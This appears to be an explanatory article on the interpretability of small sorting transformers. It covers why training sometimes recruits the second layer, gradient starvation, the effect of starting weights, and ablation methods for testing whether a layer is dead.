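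The model sometimes predicts the right number even when the largest share of attention goes to a wrong one, so the researchers suspect that both MLPs and the readout help determine the prediction.

Suppose the current number is 40 and the first attention sublayer puts 35% of its weight on 46, 45% on 52 and 20% on 61 (invented figures). Its output is a weighted sum of the three numbers' value vectors. If the MLPs can detect which numbers are in the sum, they can raise the score of 46, the smallest. Detecting them becomes harder as the sum includes more numbers. Nobody has yet traced how the MLPs select the smallest number.

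### The two-stage solution: narrowing the search

In two-stage models, both attention sublayers are more selective, each attending to about 1.5 candidates. For gaps of average size, the first sublayer gives the correct number the largest share of its attention about 86% of the time, and the second does so about 99.5% of the time.

Gatmiry and colleagues think the second attention sublayer does better because the first gives it an upper bound. Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262, 281 and 340. If the first sublayer picks 281, it is wrong, but since 281 is in the list, the correct next number can't be larger than 281. The second sublayer then has to rank only the numbers from 251 to 281 correctly, and it finds 262.

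They tested this by redirecting the first attention sublayer in 23 two-stage models trained on numbers up to 512. With 250 as the current number, they forced that sublayer to attend to a number of their choice and recorded which number the second sublayer then favored. The favored number was usually between 250 and the chosen one, and it rose with the chosen number until it leveled off at about 300. The pattern also broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the bound seems to matter mainly at intermediate distances.

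The bound reaches the second attention sublayer through its queries. Redirecting the first attention sublayer at the current position strongly changed the second one's scores, but redirecting it at the positions that supply the keys made almost no difference. The first attention sublayer often spreads its weight over several numbers. When the researchers split the weight evenly among up to four numbers, the second sublayer followed the smallest more closely than the average. Sorting requires this because the smallest candidate gives the tightest bound.

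Most of this information passes through the first MLP. In 13 of 15 two-stage models, the second attention sublayer worked almost as well with m₁ alone as its input, without e or a₁. In all 17 two-stage models tested for direct contributions to the rest of the model, removing a₁ after the first MLP had used it left at least 98.5% of predictions unchanged. Removing m₁ just before the readout left at least 91% unchanged in 12 of the 17.

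The two removals were not tested together, but if they also work in combination, the readout in those 12 models needs only e + a₂ + m₂. The first layer is still essential because the second uses its output. In the other five models, removing m₁ before the readout changed more than half of the predictions, so the first layer also contributed directly to the answer.

In an earlier study, *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) compared the internal vectors of a two-layer sorting model with its vectors for each number. For the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92 with 43 as the current number, the vector after the second attention sublayer matched both 43 and 78. The second MLP then removed 43. This suggests a method similar to the two-stage solution, but they did not ablate either sublayer.

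### Small and large gaps

The division of work between the two layers also depends on the gap between the current number and the next. When the gap is 1, most two-stage models still predict every number correctly without the second attention sublayer. As the gap grows, the first attention sublayer shifts its attention weight to the separator and to numbers already in the output, none of which can be the answer.

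A second redirection experiment tested whether this changes what the model predicts. It used 23 two-stage models, lists of 32 numbers and a vocabulary of 512. Gatmiry and colleagues chose a wrong number from the list and tried two ways of making the model predict it. In one, they forced the first attention sublayer to attend to that number, but only along the route that bypasses the second attention sublayer. In the other, they forced the second attention sublayer to attend to it.

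At a gap of 1, both methods could change the prediction, but their success rates varied widely between seeds. In about 20% of cases, either method alone was enough. The first method had much less effect by a gap of 10 and almost none by 20, while redirecting the second attention sublayer worked nearly every time. These results are stronger evidence than the attention weights alone because they show which sublayer controls the answer.

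The first layer isn't always sufficient, even when the gap is small. In another test without the second attention sublayer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was near chance when the current number was small and approached 100% only when the number was above about 250. At a gap of 10, accuracy never rose much above 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed near zero.

### Why longer lists separate the two solutions

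The two-stage and single-stage models both sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly. On longer lists, up to all 256 numbers at once, the two-stage models remain almost perfect but the single-stage models fail, probably because the numbers in longer lists are closer together in value.

If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the next number is exactly one higher with probability K/N. For N = 256, this gives:

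| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Chance that the gap is 1 | Average count of four consecutive integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

Single gaps of 1 are common in training. On average, 0.94 of the 15 gaps in a list of 16 are gaps of 1, so a model that always failed on them could not have perfect accuracy. Several close numbers together are much rarer. Four consecutive integers appear about once in 380 lists of 16, but 15 times in a typical list of 128. The probability that a list of 16 consists entirely of consecutive integers is about one in 4 × 10²², and training used only about 250 million lists.

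The candidate sets grow as the numbers become more crowded. At 128 numbers, the first attention sublayer has 8.7 candidates on average in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models. The second attention sublayer in two-stage models also becomes less selective, with about six candidates at 256 numbers. By then, however, nearly every gap is small, and small gaps are handled mainly by the first layer.

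Changing the training length gives a more direct test. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on shuffled runs of 32 consecutive integers. Two-stage models made no errors, while single-stage models got 89% of the numbers right. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, also made no errors on such runs. So single-stage models can learn to sort crowded lists if the training data contain enough close numbers.

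Every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit fell as the training lists grew longer. Two-stage models usually handled larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

Models that use the second attention sublayer don't always generalize to longer lists. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers generalized almost perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists generalized fully. Among those trained on lists of four, accuracy on lists of 256 numbers was higher when the first attention sublayer attended more to the unsorted list at gaps of 1. This correlation of 0.77 supports the idea that how the layers divide the task matters, but doesn't establish it.

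Earlier sorting experiments found similar failures. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on lists of up to eight numbers below 256. The models confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and their attention became less focused once they had output more than eight numbers. Their accuracy on lists of 100 numbers was below 10%. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems by pointing out that longer lists contain more close numbers.

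Awasthi and Gupta trained two-layer models on lists of up to 20 numbers, most with five or fewer. The models correctly sorted under 1% of lists of 100 numbers. Training them on a second task, finding the number that follows a given one in sorted order, raised this to 52%. When a tenth of the training lists also contained many repeated numbers, accuracy reached 93%. Without the second task, the extra repeats didn't help.

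Longer lists also dilute attention. Suppose the right number's score is 5 higher than every other score, so its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times each of the others. It gets 91% of the attention among 16 numbers but only 37% among 256. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that this spreading is unavoidable as the number of positions grows. When Awasthi and Gupta made the scores sharper for longer lists, accuracy at length 100 rose from 0% to 45% without the second task. An upper bound can have a similar effect because fewer numbers share the attention.

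### A second head in the same layer

The failure on long lists comes from relying on a single head, so good length generalization does not require two layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage models sorted long lists too. One-layer models also succeeded with two heads but failed with one.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) suggest how a second head might help. They trained one-layer, attention-only models with two heads to sort ten distinct numbers between 0 and 50. The heads usually handled different ranges of numbers. Within a narrower range, attention scores can fall more steeply from one number to the next, which makes close numbers easier to separate.

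They also varied the average gap in the training lists about tenfold. The product of the scores' steepness and the average gap stayed roughly constant, so the models learned to separate numbers about as well as their training data required. This fits the explanation for the single-stage failures, although nobody has checked whether the two-head models of Gatmiry and colleagues divide the numbers the same way.

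In all 20 one-layer models with two heads, removing either head destroyed most of the accuracy, even though one head could have done the task. But in two-layer models with two heads per layer, the second attention sublayer was still unnecessary in some seeds. When a model used an attention sublayer, it used every head in it, at least with up to three heads. Removable heads were more common with four or eight.

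Urdshals and Urdshals found that one of two heads could go unused, depending on the training data. When the gaps varied very little, one head's weights shrank until its effect was orders of magnitude smaller than the other's. With slightly more varied gaps, one head copied numbers and the other suppressed them. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average slightly raised the loss, because the head had been making correct predictions more confident. Accuracy didn't change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have made the head look dead.

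### Finding the minimum reverses the ranking

Gatmiry and colleagues next trained the same architecture to output only the smallest number in a list. Each list had 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, possibly with duplicates, which don't affect the minimum. One layer is enough because the head at the separator can give smaller numbers higher scores.

Both solution types appeared again, but this time the single-stage models generalized better to longer lists. Two-stage models did worse when many numbers lay close to the minimum, and single-stage models did worse on lists with duplicates.

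Longer lists make the first problem much more common. With 16 random numbers up to 4,096, an average of 0.4 others lie within 100 of the minimum, and with 256 numbers the average is about six. Exact copies remain fairly rare. The second-smallest of 256 numbers has another copy only about 6% of the time. The two-stage models are therefore weak on inputs that become common in longer lists, while the single-stage models' weakness matters less.

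Duplicates are difficult for attention because their weights add up. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if its score is more than ln n higher than theirs. For 15 copies, the difference must exceed 2.7. The researchers suspect that the second layer helps with duplicates, but they haven't worked out how the two-stage models find a minimum or why crowding hurts them.

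A single attention step can also fail on very large inputs, so the single-stage advantage is relative. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that, on the closely related task of finding the highest-priority item, a published network with ordinary softmax attention was right on only 22.6% of sets of 4,096 items.

### Coin denomination has no clean split

The last task was making change with a greedy rule. The model receives a set of coin denominations and a target, repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits, and writes what remains after each subtraction. With coins of 3, 10 and 25 and a target of 41, it should write 16, 6, 3 and 0. Finding the largest coin that doesn't exceed the current amount is much like sorting in the opposite direction, and one attention sublayer is enough for it.

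Gatmiry and colleagues trained on sets of eight denominations and tested on larger sets. The effect of removing the second attention sublayer varied widely across seeds, and some models kept part of their accuracy without it, so any line between single-stage and two-stage models is somewhat arbitrary here. Models that relied more on the second attention sublayer tended to generalize better, though the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

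The researchers chose the range of numbers and the scale of the initial weights so that both kinds of solution would appear in these last two tasks. The mix therefore doesn't indicate how often each kind would arise in general.

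## What decides whether training recruits the second layer

The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues differed only in their starting weights, but some came to depend on the second attention sublayer and others didn't. The most likely explanation is that the outcome depends on how early the first layer learns to sort. Training adjusts each layer to reduce the model's errors, so if the first layer learns to sort early enough, almost no error remains to train the second.

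### How the first layer can use up the gradient

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens, the gradient on each answer's score is the probability the model gives that answer minus the true probability, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. If there are 20 equally likely answers, a model that guesses gives the right one a probability of 5%, so the gradient on that answer's score is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the gradient is −0.001, which is 950 times smaller.

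All the gradients inside the model start from the differences between predicted and true probabilities. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) writes the gradient of a single weight matrix as a sum of terms, each multiplied by one of these differences. In a two-layer model, the predicted probabilities depend on the sum e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂, regardless of how much each layer contributed. If e + a₁ + m₁ already makes the right answer nearly certain, the second layer gets almost no gradient, even if it has learned nothing.

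A similar effect occurs between features of the input. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it "gradient starvation". If every example of a class has one feature and only some have another, learning the common feature shrinks the gradient for the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal coordinate. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no line could separate them, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. For the separable points, a penalty on large output scores also produced a curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not. The experiment is about features rather than layers, but the same reasoning applies to any two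 parts of a network that can reduce the same error.

### A toy model of the race

The toy model below uses three numbers to illustrate the race. It does not model sorting, but it follows a rule that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derive for linear networks with several pathways. Each weight's gradient is the product of the other weights on its path, multiplied by the error left by all the paths combined.

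Let the output be a + bc and the target 1. The weight a is the one-layer route, and the product bc is the two-layer route, which contributes only if both of its weights have grown. The loss is half the squared error, and E is the remaining error, 1 − a − bc. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

rate of a = vE

rate of b = cE

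rate of c = bE

The number v is the learning speed of the one-layer route relative to the other route. Here a starts at 0, and b and c start at 0.01. At first E is close to 1, so with v = 1 the one-layer route grows at a rate of about 1, while b and c each grow at a rate of about 0.01.

All three rates are proportional to E, so it is convenient to measure progress by S, the error accumulated over time (the area under the curve of E). In terms of S, a grows steadily, while b and c grow exponentially and stay equal:

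a = vS and b = c = 0.01eˢ

Training ends when the error reaches zero, which gives an equation for S:

vS + 0.0001e²ˢ = 1

With v = 1, the solution is S ≈ 1. By then the two-layer route, bc, has grown by a factor of about e², from 0.0001 to 0.0007, and the rest of the output comes from a. With v = 0.1, the one-layer route grows much more slowly, so S reaches 4.32 and bc ends at 0.57.

| Speed v of the one-layer route | Accumulated error S | Final a | Final bc |
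|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.22 | 3.74 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 4.48 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Deleting bc from the first model would lower its output from 1 to 0.9993, so its two-layer route is effectively dead. Deleting bc from the model with v = 0.1 would lower the output to 0.43.

The threshold between these outcomes is the speed v at which the two routes, each acting alone, would finish at the same S. The one-layer route would finish at S = 1/v. The two-layer route would finish when 0.01eˢ = 1, so S = ln 100, or about 4.6. These are equal when v = 1/ln 100, or about 0.22. The change between outcomes is gradual, with bc supplying only 18% of the output at that speed and half of it when v is about 0.12.

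The starting weights matter too. With v = 0.22, starting b and c at 0.1 instead of 0.01 raises the final bc from 0.18 to 0.56. Starting the two weights at unequal values also raises it. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.001 have the same product as 0.01 and 0.01, but bc ends at 0.43 instead of 0.18.

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this second effect in a linear network with two pathways that could each learn the whole task. For each pathway, the squared output weight minus the squared size of the input weights stays constant during training, and the pathway learns faster when this imbalance is larger. If one pathway's imbalance is sufficiently larger than the other's, it finishes learning before the other starts, and the slower one never becomes active. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reports a similar result in a model of ReLU networks,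 where the slower pathways stayed inactive even though all six trained at once.

Timing also matters. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes an experiment that stopped one of two pathways from learning for 15 epochs (passes through the training data). Doing this at the start of training changed what each pathway learned, but doing it after 100 epochs did not. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

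A small difference in starting weights can matter much more when a route through the network multiplies more weights together. Suppose two routes compete, each a product of equal weights, and the weights start at 0.010 in one route and 0.013 in the other. With two weights per route, both routes grow in the same proportion and the second ends up with 63% of the output, but with three it ends up with over 99.9%. An attention sublayer multiplies several matrices together, so a transformer may be similarly sensitive to its starting weights.

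### Changing the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues found that the scale of each layer's starting weights affects whether a model becomes two-stage. They trained models to sort 16 numbers between 1 and 128, changing the scale in one layer at a time and using 100 seeds for each setting. With both scales at 0.010, 26% of the models were two-stage. All were two-stage when they raised only the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none were when they raised only the first layer's to 0.012.

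Since only the starting weights changed, this is strong evidence that they affect the outcome, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that larger weights produce larger gradients at first, so the larger layer may develop sooner, and a large first layer may solve the task before the second becomes involved. They point out that the second attention sublayer in single-stage models almost never attends to the number the model predicts, as we would expect if it had never received a useful gradient. But that observation comes from finished models. Recording each layer's gradient during training would test the explanation more directly.

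The optimizer complicates this explanation. The researchers used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a larger step. In an extreme version of this rule, every weight moves at the same speed as long as any error remains. The toy model with v = 1 would then end with bc at 0.39 instead of 0.0007, so the one-layer route would no longer stop the other route from developing.

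The remaining error probably still matters under AdamW. When it is close to zero, the gradient depends mostly on which lists happen to be in the batch, so the steps go in mostly random directions and tend to cancel. *Gradient Starvation* also found that switching to Adam, a close relative of AdamW, didn't change the result in its two-class example. But the claim that larger starting weights win because their gradients are larger needs more support.

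At the full learning rate of 0.03, a typical AdamW step can change a weight by about 0.03, which is three times its typical starting size. If a difference in starting size between 0.010 and 0.012 still affects the outcome, it probably does so very early in training. Researchers don't yet know whether they can predict the final solution that early.

Changing both scales together gave less regular results. When both were very small, about half of the models were two-stage. When both were large, nearly all were single-stage. In between, some scales favored one solution and some the other. (The caption to the researchers' plot describes this a little differently, with single-stage models dominating everywhere outside a narrow range.)

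The toy model doesn't predict this pattern. In the toy, larger starting values for b and c help the two-layer route, but in the sorting models, large scales in both layers favored the single-stage solution. One reason may be that the toy's one-layer route is a single weight that starts at zero. In a transformer, raising both scales also gives the first layer a head start.

Every model needed its first attention sublayer to sort. If the two layers were equally likely to learn the task first, some models should have sorted with the second attention sublayer alone. The first layer may have an advantage because both MLPs can process what its attention sublayer collects, while only the second MLP can process what the second attention sublayer collects.

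Starting with the larger second layer also made some models worse at sorting long lists than ordinary two-stage models. The worst of them seemed to rely more on the second layer than on the first.

### Harder tasks and narrower models

In the toy model, slowing the one-layer route gives the two-layer route time to grow. Gatmiry and colleagues found something similar when they made sorting harder for a single attention sublayer:

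| Setting | Value | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number in the vocabulary | 64 | Almost none |
| | 512 | Most |
| Width of the residual stream | 32 | All |
| | 80 | None |

Researchers trained models with 100 random seeds at each vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary may put the vectors for neighboring numbers closer together, which would make it harder for one attention sublayer to rank them. Finding the minimum is easier than sorting, and two-stage solutions to it appeared at appreciable rates only at a vocabulary size of 4,096, compared with 256 for sorting.

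The experiment doesn't isolate the difficulty of ranking as the cause, because vocabulary size changes other things too. With lists of 16, increasing the vocabulary from 64 to 512 raises the average gap between neighboring numbers in the sorted list from 3.8 to 30. Each number also appears less often in training, about 128 times per step instead of 1,024. That could slow both solutions, though in the toy model slowing both equally wouldn't change the outcome.

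The width experiment kept the vocabulary at 256 and used 70 successful seeds at each width. The two solutions were equally common at a width of about 61. In a wider stream, the vectors for different numbers can be closer to perpendicular, so attention can rank the numbers with smaller weights. The researchers suggest that training reaches such a solution more easily because the weights start small.

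They summarize both results by saying that training recruits the second layer when the task is hard relative to the model's capacity. The effect of list length fits this summary less neatly. With the vocabulary fixed at 256, they trained 50 seeds at each of several list lengths between 4 and 64, and the two-stage share did not rise or fall steadily with length.

A longer list is harder, but it also has fewer large gaps and gives the model more predictions to learn from. These changes could affect the two solutions differently, but no one has measured their separate effects.

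### More layers than the task needs

If spare layers went unused by default, adding more should make no difference. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by training four-layer models with one head per layer on lists of 16 numbers up to 128, using 50 seeds. They then removed attention sublayers and counted how many each model needed to keep at least 99.9% accuracy.

With the same starting scale of 0.010 in every layer, some four-layer models needed two attention sublayers to sort, some three and some all four. None could sort with just one, compared with 74% of two-layer models with the same vocabulary and scale. The comparison isn't exact because the four-layer models trained for 20,000 steps instead of 60,000 and at a lower learning rate. Still, it suggests that extra layers make the one-layer solution less likely, perhaps because a model with more layers is more likely to have a later one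 start learning before the first has finished.

With the scale of the last three layers lowered to 0.005, 14 of 50 models could sort using only the first attention sublayer. So relative scale still mattered, but less than in the two-layer models, where a first layer 20% larger in scale than the second was enough to make every model single-stage.

The attention sublayers that a model needed were always its earliest ones. A model that needed two used the first and second, never the first and third. If training were equally likely to recruit any of the later layers, some models should have skipped one. The researchers did not work out what the three- and four-layer solutions do, and found no sign that each extra layer narrows the search a little further.

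### What transformers learn first

Learning an easy rule first doesn't always prevent a model from recruiting the second layer. Bietti and colleagues trained models on sequences of 256 characters that followed letter-pair statistics from Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters had a successor that stayed the same throughout a sequence but changed between sequences. The ordinary pairs were predictable from the current character alone, but the triggers called for induction. One-layer models predicted the triggers' successors with about 55% accuracy, while two-layer models reached over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied.

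A simplified two-layer model learned the ordinary pairs first and the induction circuit later. The ordinary pairs don't help predict what follows a trigger, so the error at those positions remained and could still train the circuit. In the experiments by Musat and colleagues, by contrast, memorized pairs often predicted the answer, and induction developed more slowly.

In the induction circuit, the second layer began learning before the first. Bietti and colleagues found this by freezing parts of the model for the first 300 steps. The attention weights in both layers learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix, which turns the attended tokens into scores, began to learn. This matrix can learn while attention is still spread evenly, because the correct answer has already appeared in the sequence, so it is part of the average. The second layer's matching weights learn next, followed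 by the first layer's previous-token weights.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a related result for a one-layer model that checks whether a string contains a particular symbol. The model can learn the task if training takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then finishes training the output weights. The model fails if training starts with a single step on the attention weights and then changes only the output weights. Training can't tune the attention weights to the right symbol until the output weights have begun to distinguish it from the others.

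If attention in deeper models also generally starts learning late, there may be little error left for a second attention sublayer to reduce. This is an extrapolation, since the proof covers only one layer and one simple task.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a two-layer model that first learns a one-layer solution and later replaces it. Each training sequence followed a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. At first, the model predicted the next state from how often each state had appeared so far. It didn't use the second layer for this, because the first attention sublayer collected the frequencies and the first MLP turned them into a prediction.

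When the training data contained many different tables, the model then switched abruptly to induction, which uses the second attention sublayer. With few tables, it memorized them instead. The paper attributes the boundary between these outcomes to a difference in how fast the model learns the competing circuits. With an intermediate number of tables, however, the model learned induction first and later replaced it with memorization, which achieved a lower training loss.

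By contrast, none of the 775 sorting models that Gatmiry and colleagues checked in the width experiment changed from single-stage to two-stage, or the reverse, between the checks at 60,000 and 100,000 steps, though sixteen stopped sorting correctly. A likely reason for the difference is how much error the early solution leaves. A model that uses only state frequencies predicts poorly, so it can still improve by recruiting the second layer, whereas a single-stage sorting model already has almost no loss on its training lists.

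### Does training prefer simple solutions?

Many researchers believe that training has a simplicity bias, meaning it tends to find simple solutions when several fit the data. Some also believe that simple solutions generalize better. The sorting experiments test both ideas, at least if a solution that uses fewer attention sublayers counts as simpler.

The evidence for the first idea is mixed. Most two-layer models were single-stage at the standard scale, and nearly all were when the vocabulary was small or the starting weights were large. But every model with a width of 32 was two-stage, even though they all had enough layers for the single-stage solution. None of the four-layer models with equal starting scales used just one attention sublayer. Changing the second layer's starting scale by 30% also made every model two-stage, which would be hard to reconcile with a general preference for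 fewer layers.

The number of layers may be the wrong measure of a solution's simplicity. If a narrow model needs very large weights to sort with one attention sublayer, using two sublayers with smaller weights could be simpler in the sense that training reaches that solution sooner. This would explain the width results, but the explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a solution is simple were that training found it. Comparing weight sizes in single-stage and two-stage models of the same width would help settle this.

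Training also doesn't always find the simplest rule on balanced brackets. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer models on only 50 sequences to report the depth at each position. With weight decay, every run learned to count and generalized to new sequences. No run did so without weight decay, and those models instead relied on attention patterns tied to particular positions, much like a lookup table. At least with so little data, any preference for counting therefore came from weight decay. Xu did not test whether the models needed their second layer.

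The second idea, that simpler solutions generalize better, fails for sorting but holds for finding the minimum. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is the same in training and testing, but can make a model less robust if it isn't. The same is probably true of leaving a layer unused.

The single-stage models make mistakes on long runs of consecutive integers, but the training data almost never expose these mistakes. They therefore add almost nothing to the training loss and produce no gradient that could recruit the second layer to correct them.

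## How to test whether a layer is dead

A two-layer model with a dead second layer can score as well on ordinary inputs as one that needs both layers. Attention maps, weight norms and probe results do not reliably show whether a layer is dead, so the main test is to remove parts of the trained model and see how its performance changes. A single removal is rarely conclusive. The table lists tests for the second layer and the result to expect from each if the layer is dead.

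| Test | Expected result for a dead second layer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the second attention sublayer, the second MLP, then both | No loss with both gone | Whether other inputs need the layer |
| Compare zero, mean and resample ablation | No loss under zero ablation | If there is a loss, whether the replacement caused it |
| Remove the first layer, then both layers | Accuracy falls to chance both times | Whether the second layer repeats the first layer's answer |
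| Test rare types of input and longer inputs separately | No loss in any group | Inputs outside those groups |
| Repeat with other seeds | No loss in some or all seeds | Why the seeds differ |
| Train a one-layer model | It usually solves the task | Whether the two-layer model uses only one layer |
| Measure how much the first layer changes the second layer's output | Any value is possible | Whether that output matters |

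### Removing each part of the layer

The second layer adds a₂ and m₂ to the residual stream. Removing a₂ alone, m₂ alone and both together can give different results, so it is worth testing all three. Gatmiry and colleagues removed only a₂ from their sorting models, so their results establish that the attention sublayer is dead, but not that the whole layer is.

Suppose the right answer is 1 point behind another answer after the first layer, and a₂ and m₂ each add 2 points to the right answer's score. Removing only one of them still leaves the right answer 1 point ahead, so neither seems necessary. But the model makes a mistake when both are removed, because the right answer is then 1 point behind.

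The second MLP can also seem necessary in a dead layer. Suppose a₂ adds 3 points to a wrong answer, and m₂ responds by subtracting 3. Removing only m₂ leaves the extra points and may cause an error, but removing both a₂ and m₂ changes nothing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this pattern erasure in *The Hydra Effect*. They found a partial version of it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where late MLPs lowered the score of the most likely next token.

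Removing a₂ may also do damage simply because the second MLP then gets a kind of input it never received in training. One check is to save m₂ from a normal run and hold it at that value while removing a₂. This measures the direct effect of a₂ on the answer. Letting the model recompute m₂ gives the total effect, which includes the MLP's response.

If the total effect is large but the direct effect is small, a₂ may be giving the MLP useful information, or its absence may just disrupt the MLP. Removing the whole layer helps distinguish the two. If that does no harm, the MLP's output wasn't needed, and the earlier damage came from the disruption.

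### Choosing a replacement for the missing output

Zero ablation is the natural first test for a whole layer. If neither accuracy nor loss gets worse, other tests on those inputs are mostly unnecessary. If either gets worse, the cause may be the zeros themselves rather than the loss of useful computation.

In a task with three equally likely answers, A, B and C, the first layer might score the right answer 2 points above the others but also give A 3 extra points on every input. If the second layer always subtracts 3 points from A, the intact model is always right. Zero ablation removes this subtraction, so A beats B by 3 points to 2 even when B is correct. The model then answers A every time, and accuracy falls to 33%. Mean ablation keeps the subtraction, so accuracy stays at 100%.

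Resample ablation can mislead in a different way. Suppose the first layer has no bias toward A, and the second layer adds 3 points to whichever answer the first layer scores highest. Zero ablation leaves the right answer 2 points ahead. Mean ablation adds 1 point to every answer, which doesn't change their order. But resample ablation uses the second layer's output from another input, so two-thirds of the time it adds 3 points to a wrong answer, which then wins.

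| What the second layer does | Intact model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 points from A on every input | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Adds 3 points to the first layer's answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Neither layer supplies information that the first layer lacks. All the errors come from the replacement values, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

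Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

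The measured damage can depend heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2-small on the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from those three methods was spoofing.

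If the damage disappears under optimal ablation, the model needs at most a constant from the layer. If the damage persists, the part of the layer's output that varies with the input is probably useful. This inference is fairly safe for the whole second layer, because only the readout and perhaps a normalization step come after it. For an earlier component, even the best constant may disrupt later computation.

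Published work often uses more than one ablation method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because a reduced model then had to keep more of its components to perform well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation, then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation. Repeating the test with a second method takes almost no extra compute in a two-layer model.

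Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different methods on one scale. They studied language models that judge statements as true or false, and paired each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. Let a be a component's activation on one statement, m the midpoint between its activations on the pair, and v the replacement value. The dose is then

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

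A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement.

If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 3. Replacing the activation with 3 gives a dose of 0 for both statements. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.5 for the true statement, which is more extreme than the −1 from swapping the two activations. For the false statement the dose is +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

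### Removing the first layer, then both

Even if the second layer is removable by every method, it may be a backup for the first. The check is to remove the first layer alone and then both. A single number can summarize the accuracies:

interaction of the losses = loss from removing both − loss from removing the first − loss from removing the second

In the invented example with 20 equally likely answers, the interaction is 0 (95 − 95 − 0) if the second layer is dead, 95 if the layers are redundant, 55 (95 − 40 − 0) if one layer is a partial backup for the other, and −95 if both layers are necessary.

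An interaction of zero doesn't prove that a layer is dead, because two layers that contribute separately can also have an interaction of zero. The effect of removing each layer alone therefore has to be reported with it. Once removing the first layer has brought accuracy down to chance, removing the second can't lower it much further, even if the second layer still carries some information about the answer. Comparing the answer scores or the loss can reveal that information.

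Gong and colleagues used the same comparison to find backup heads in GPT-2-small. They ranked heads by how much more damage removing each one did once the three primary heads were gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method that examined only the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and the ranking fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

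### Self-repair

Later components can compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it on factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced an attention sublayer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, then compared how much the sublayer had directly added to the top token's score with how far that score fell after the ablation.

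Ablating a layer should lower the top token's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the ablation may also disrupt later layers. *The Hydra Effect* found that the score fell by less than this for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. The late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less.

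*The Hydra Effect* reports that in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a sublayer that had added 3 points would appear to add only 0.9. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so training with missing parts can't explain the recovery.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many later components already oppose the signal from an earlier one in the intact model. They call these later components counterweights. Weakening the earlier signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like compensation. Self-repair may therefore not require any component to switch on.

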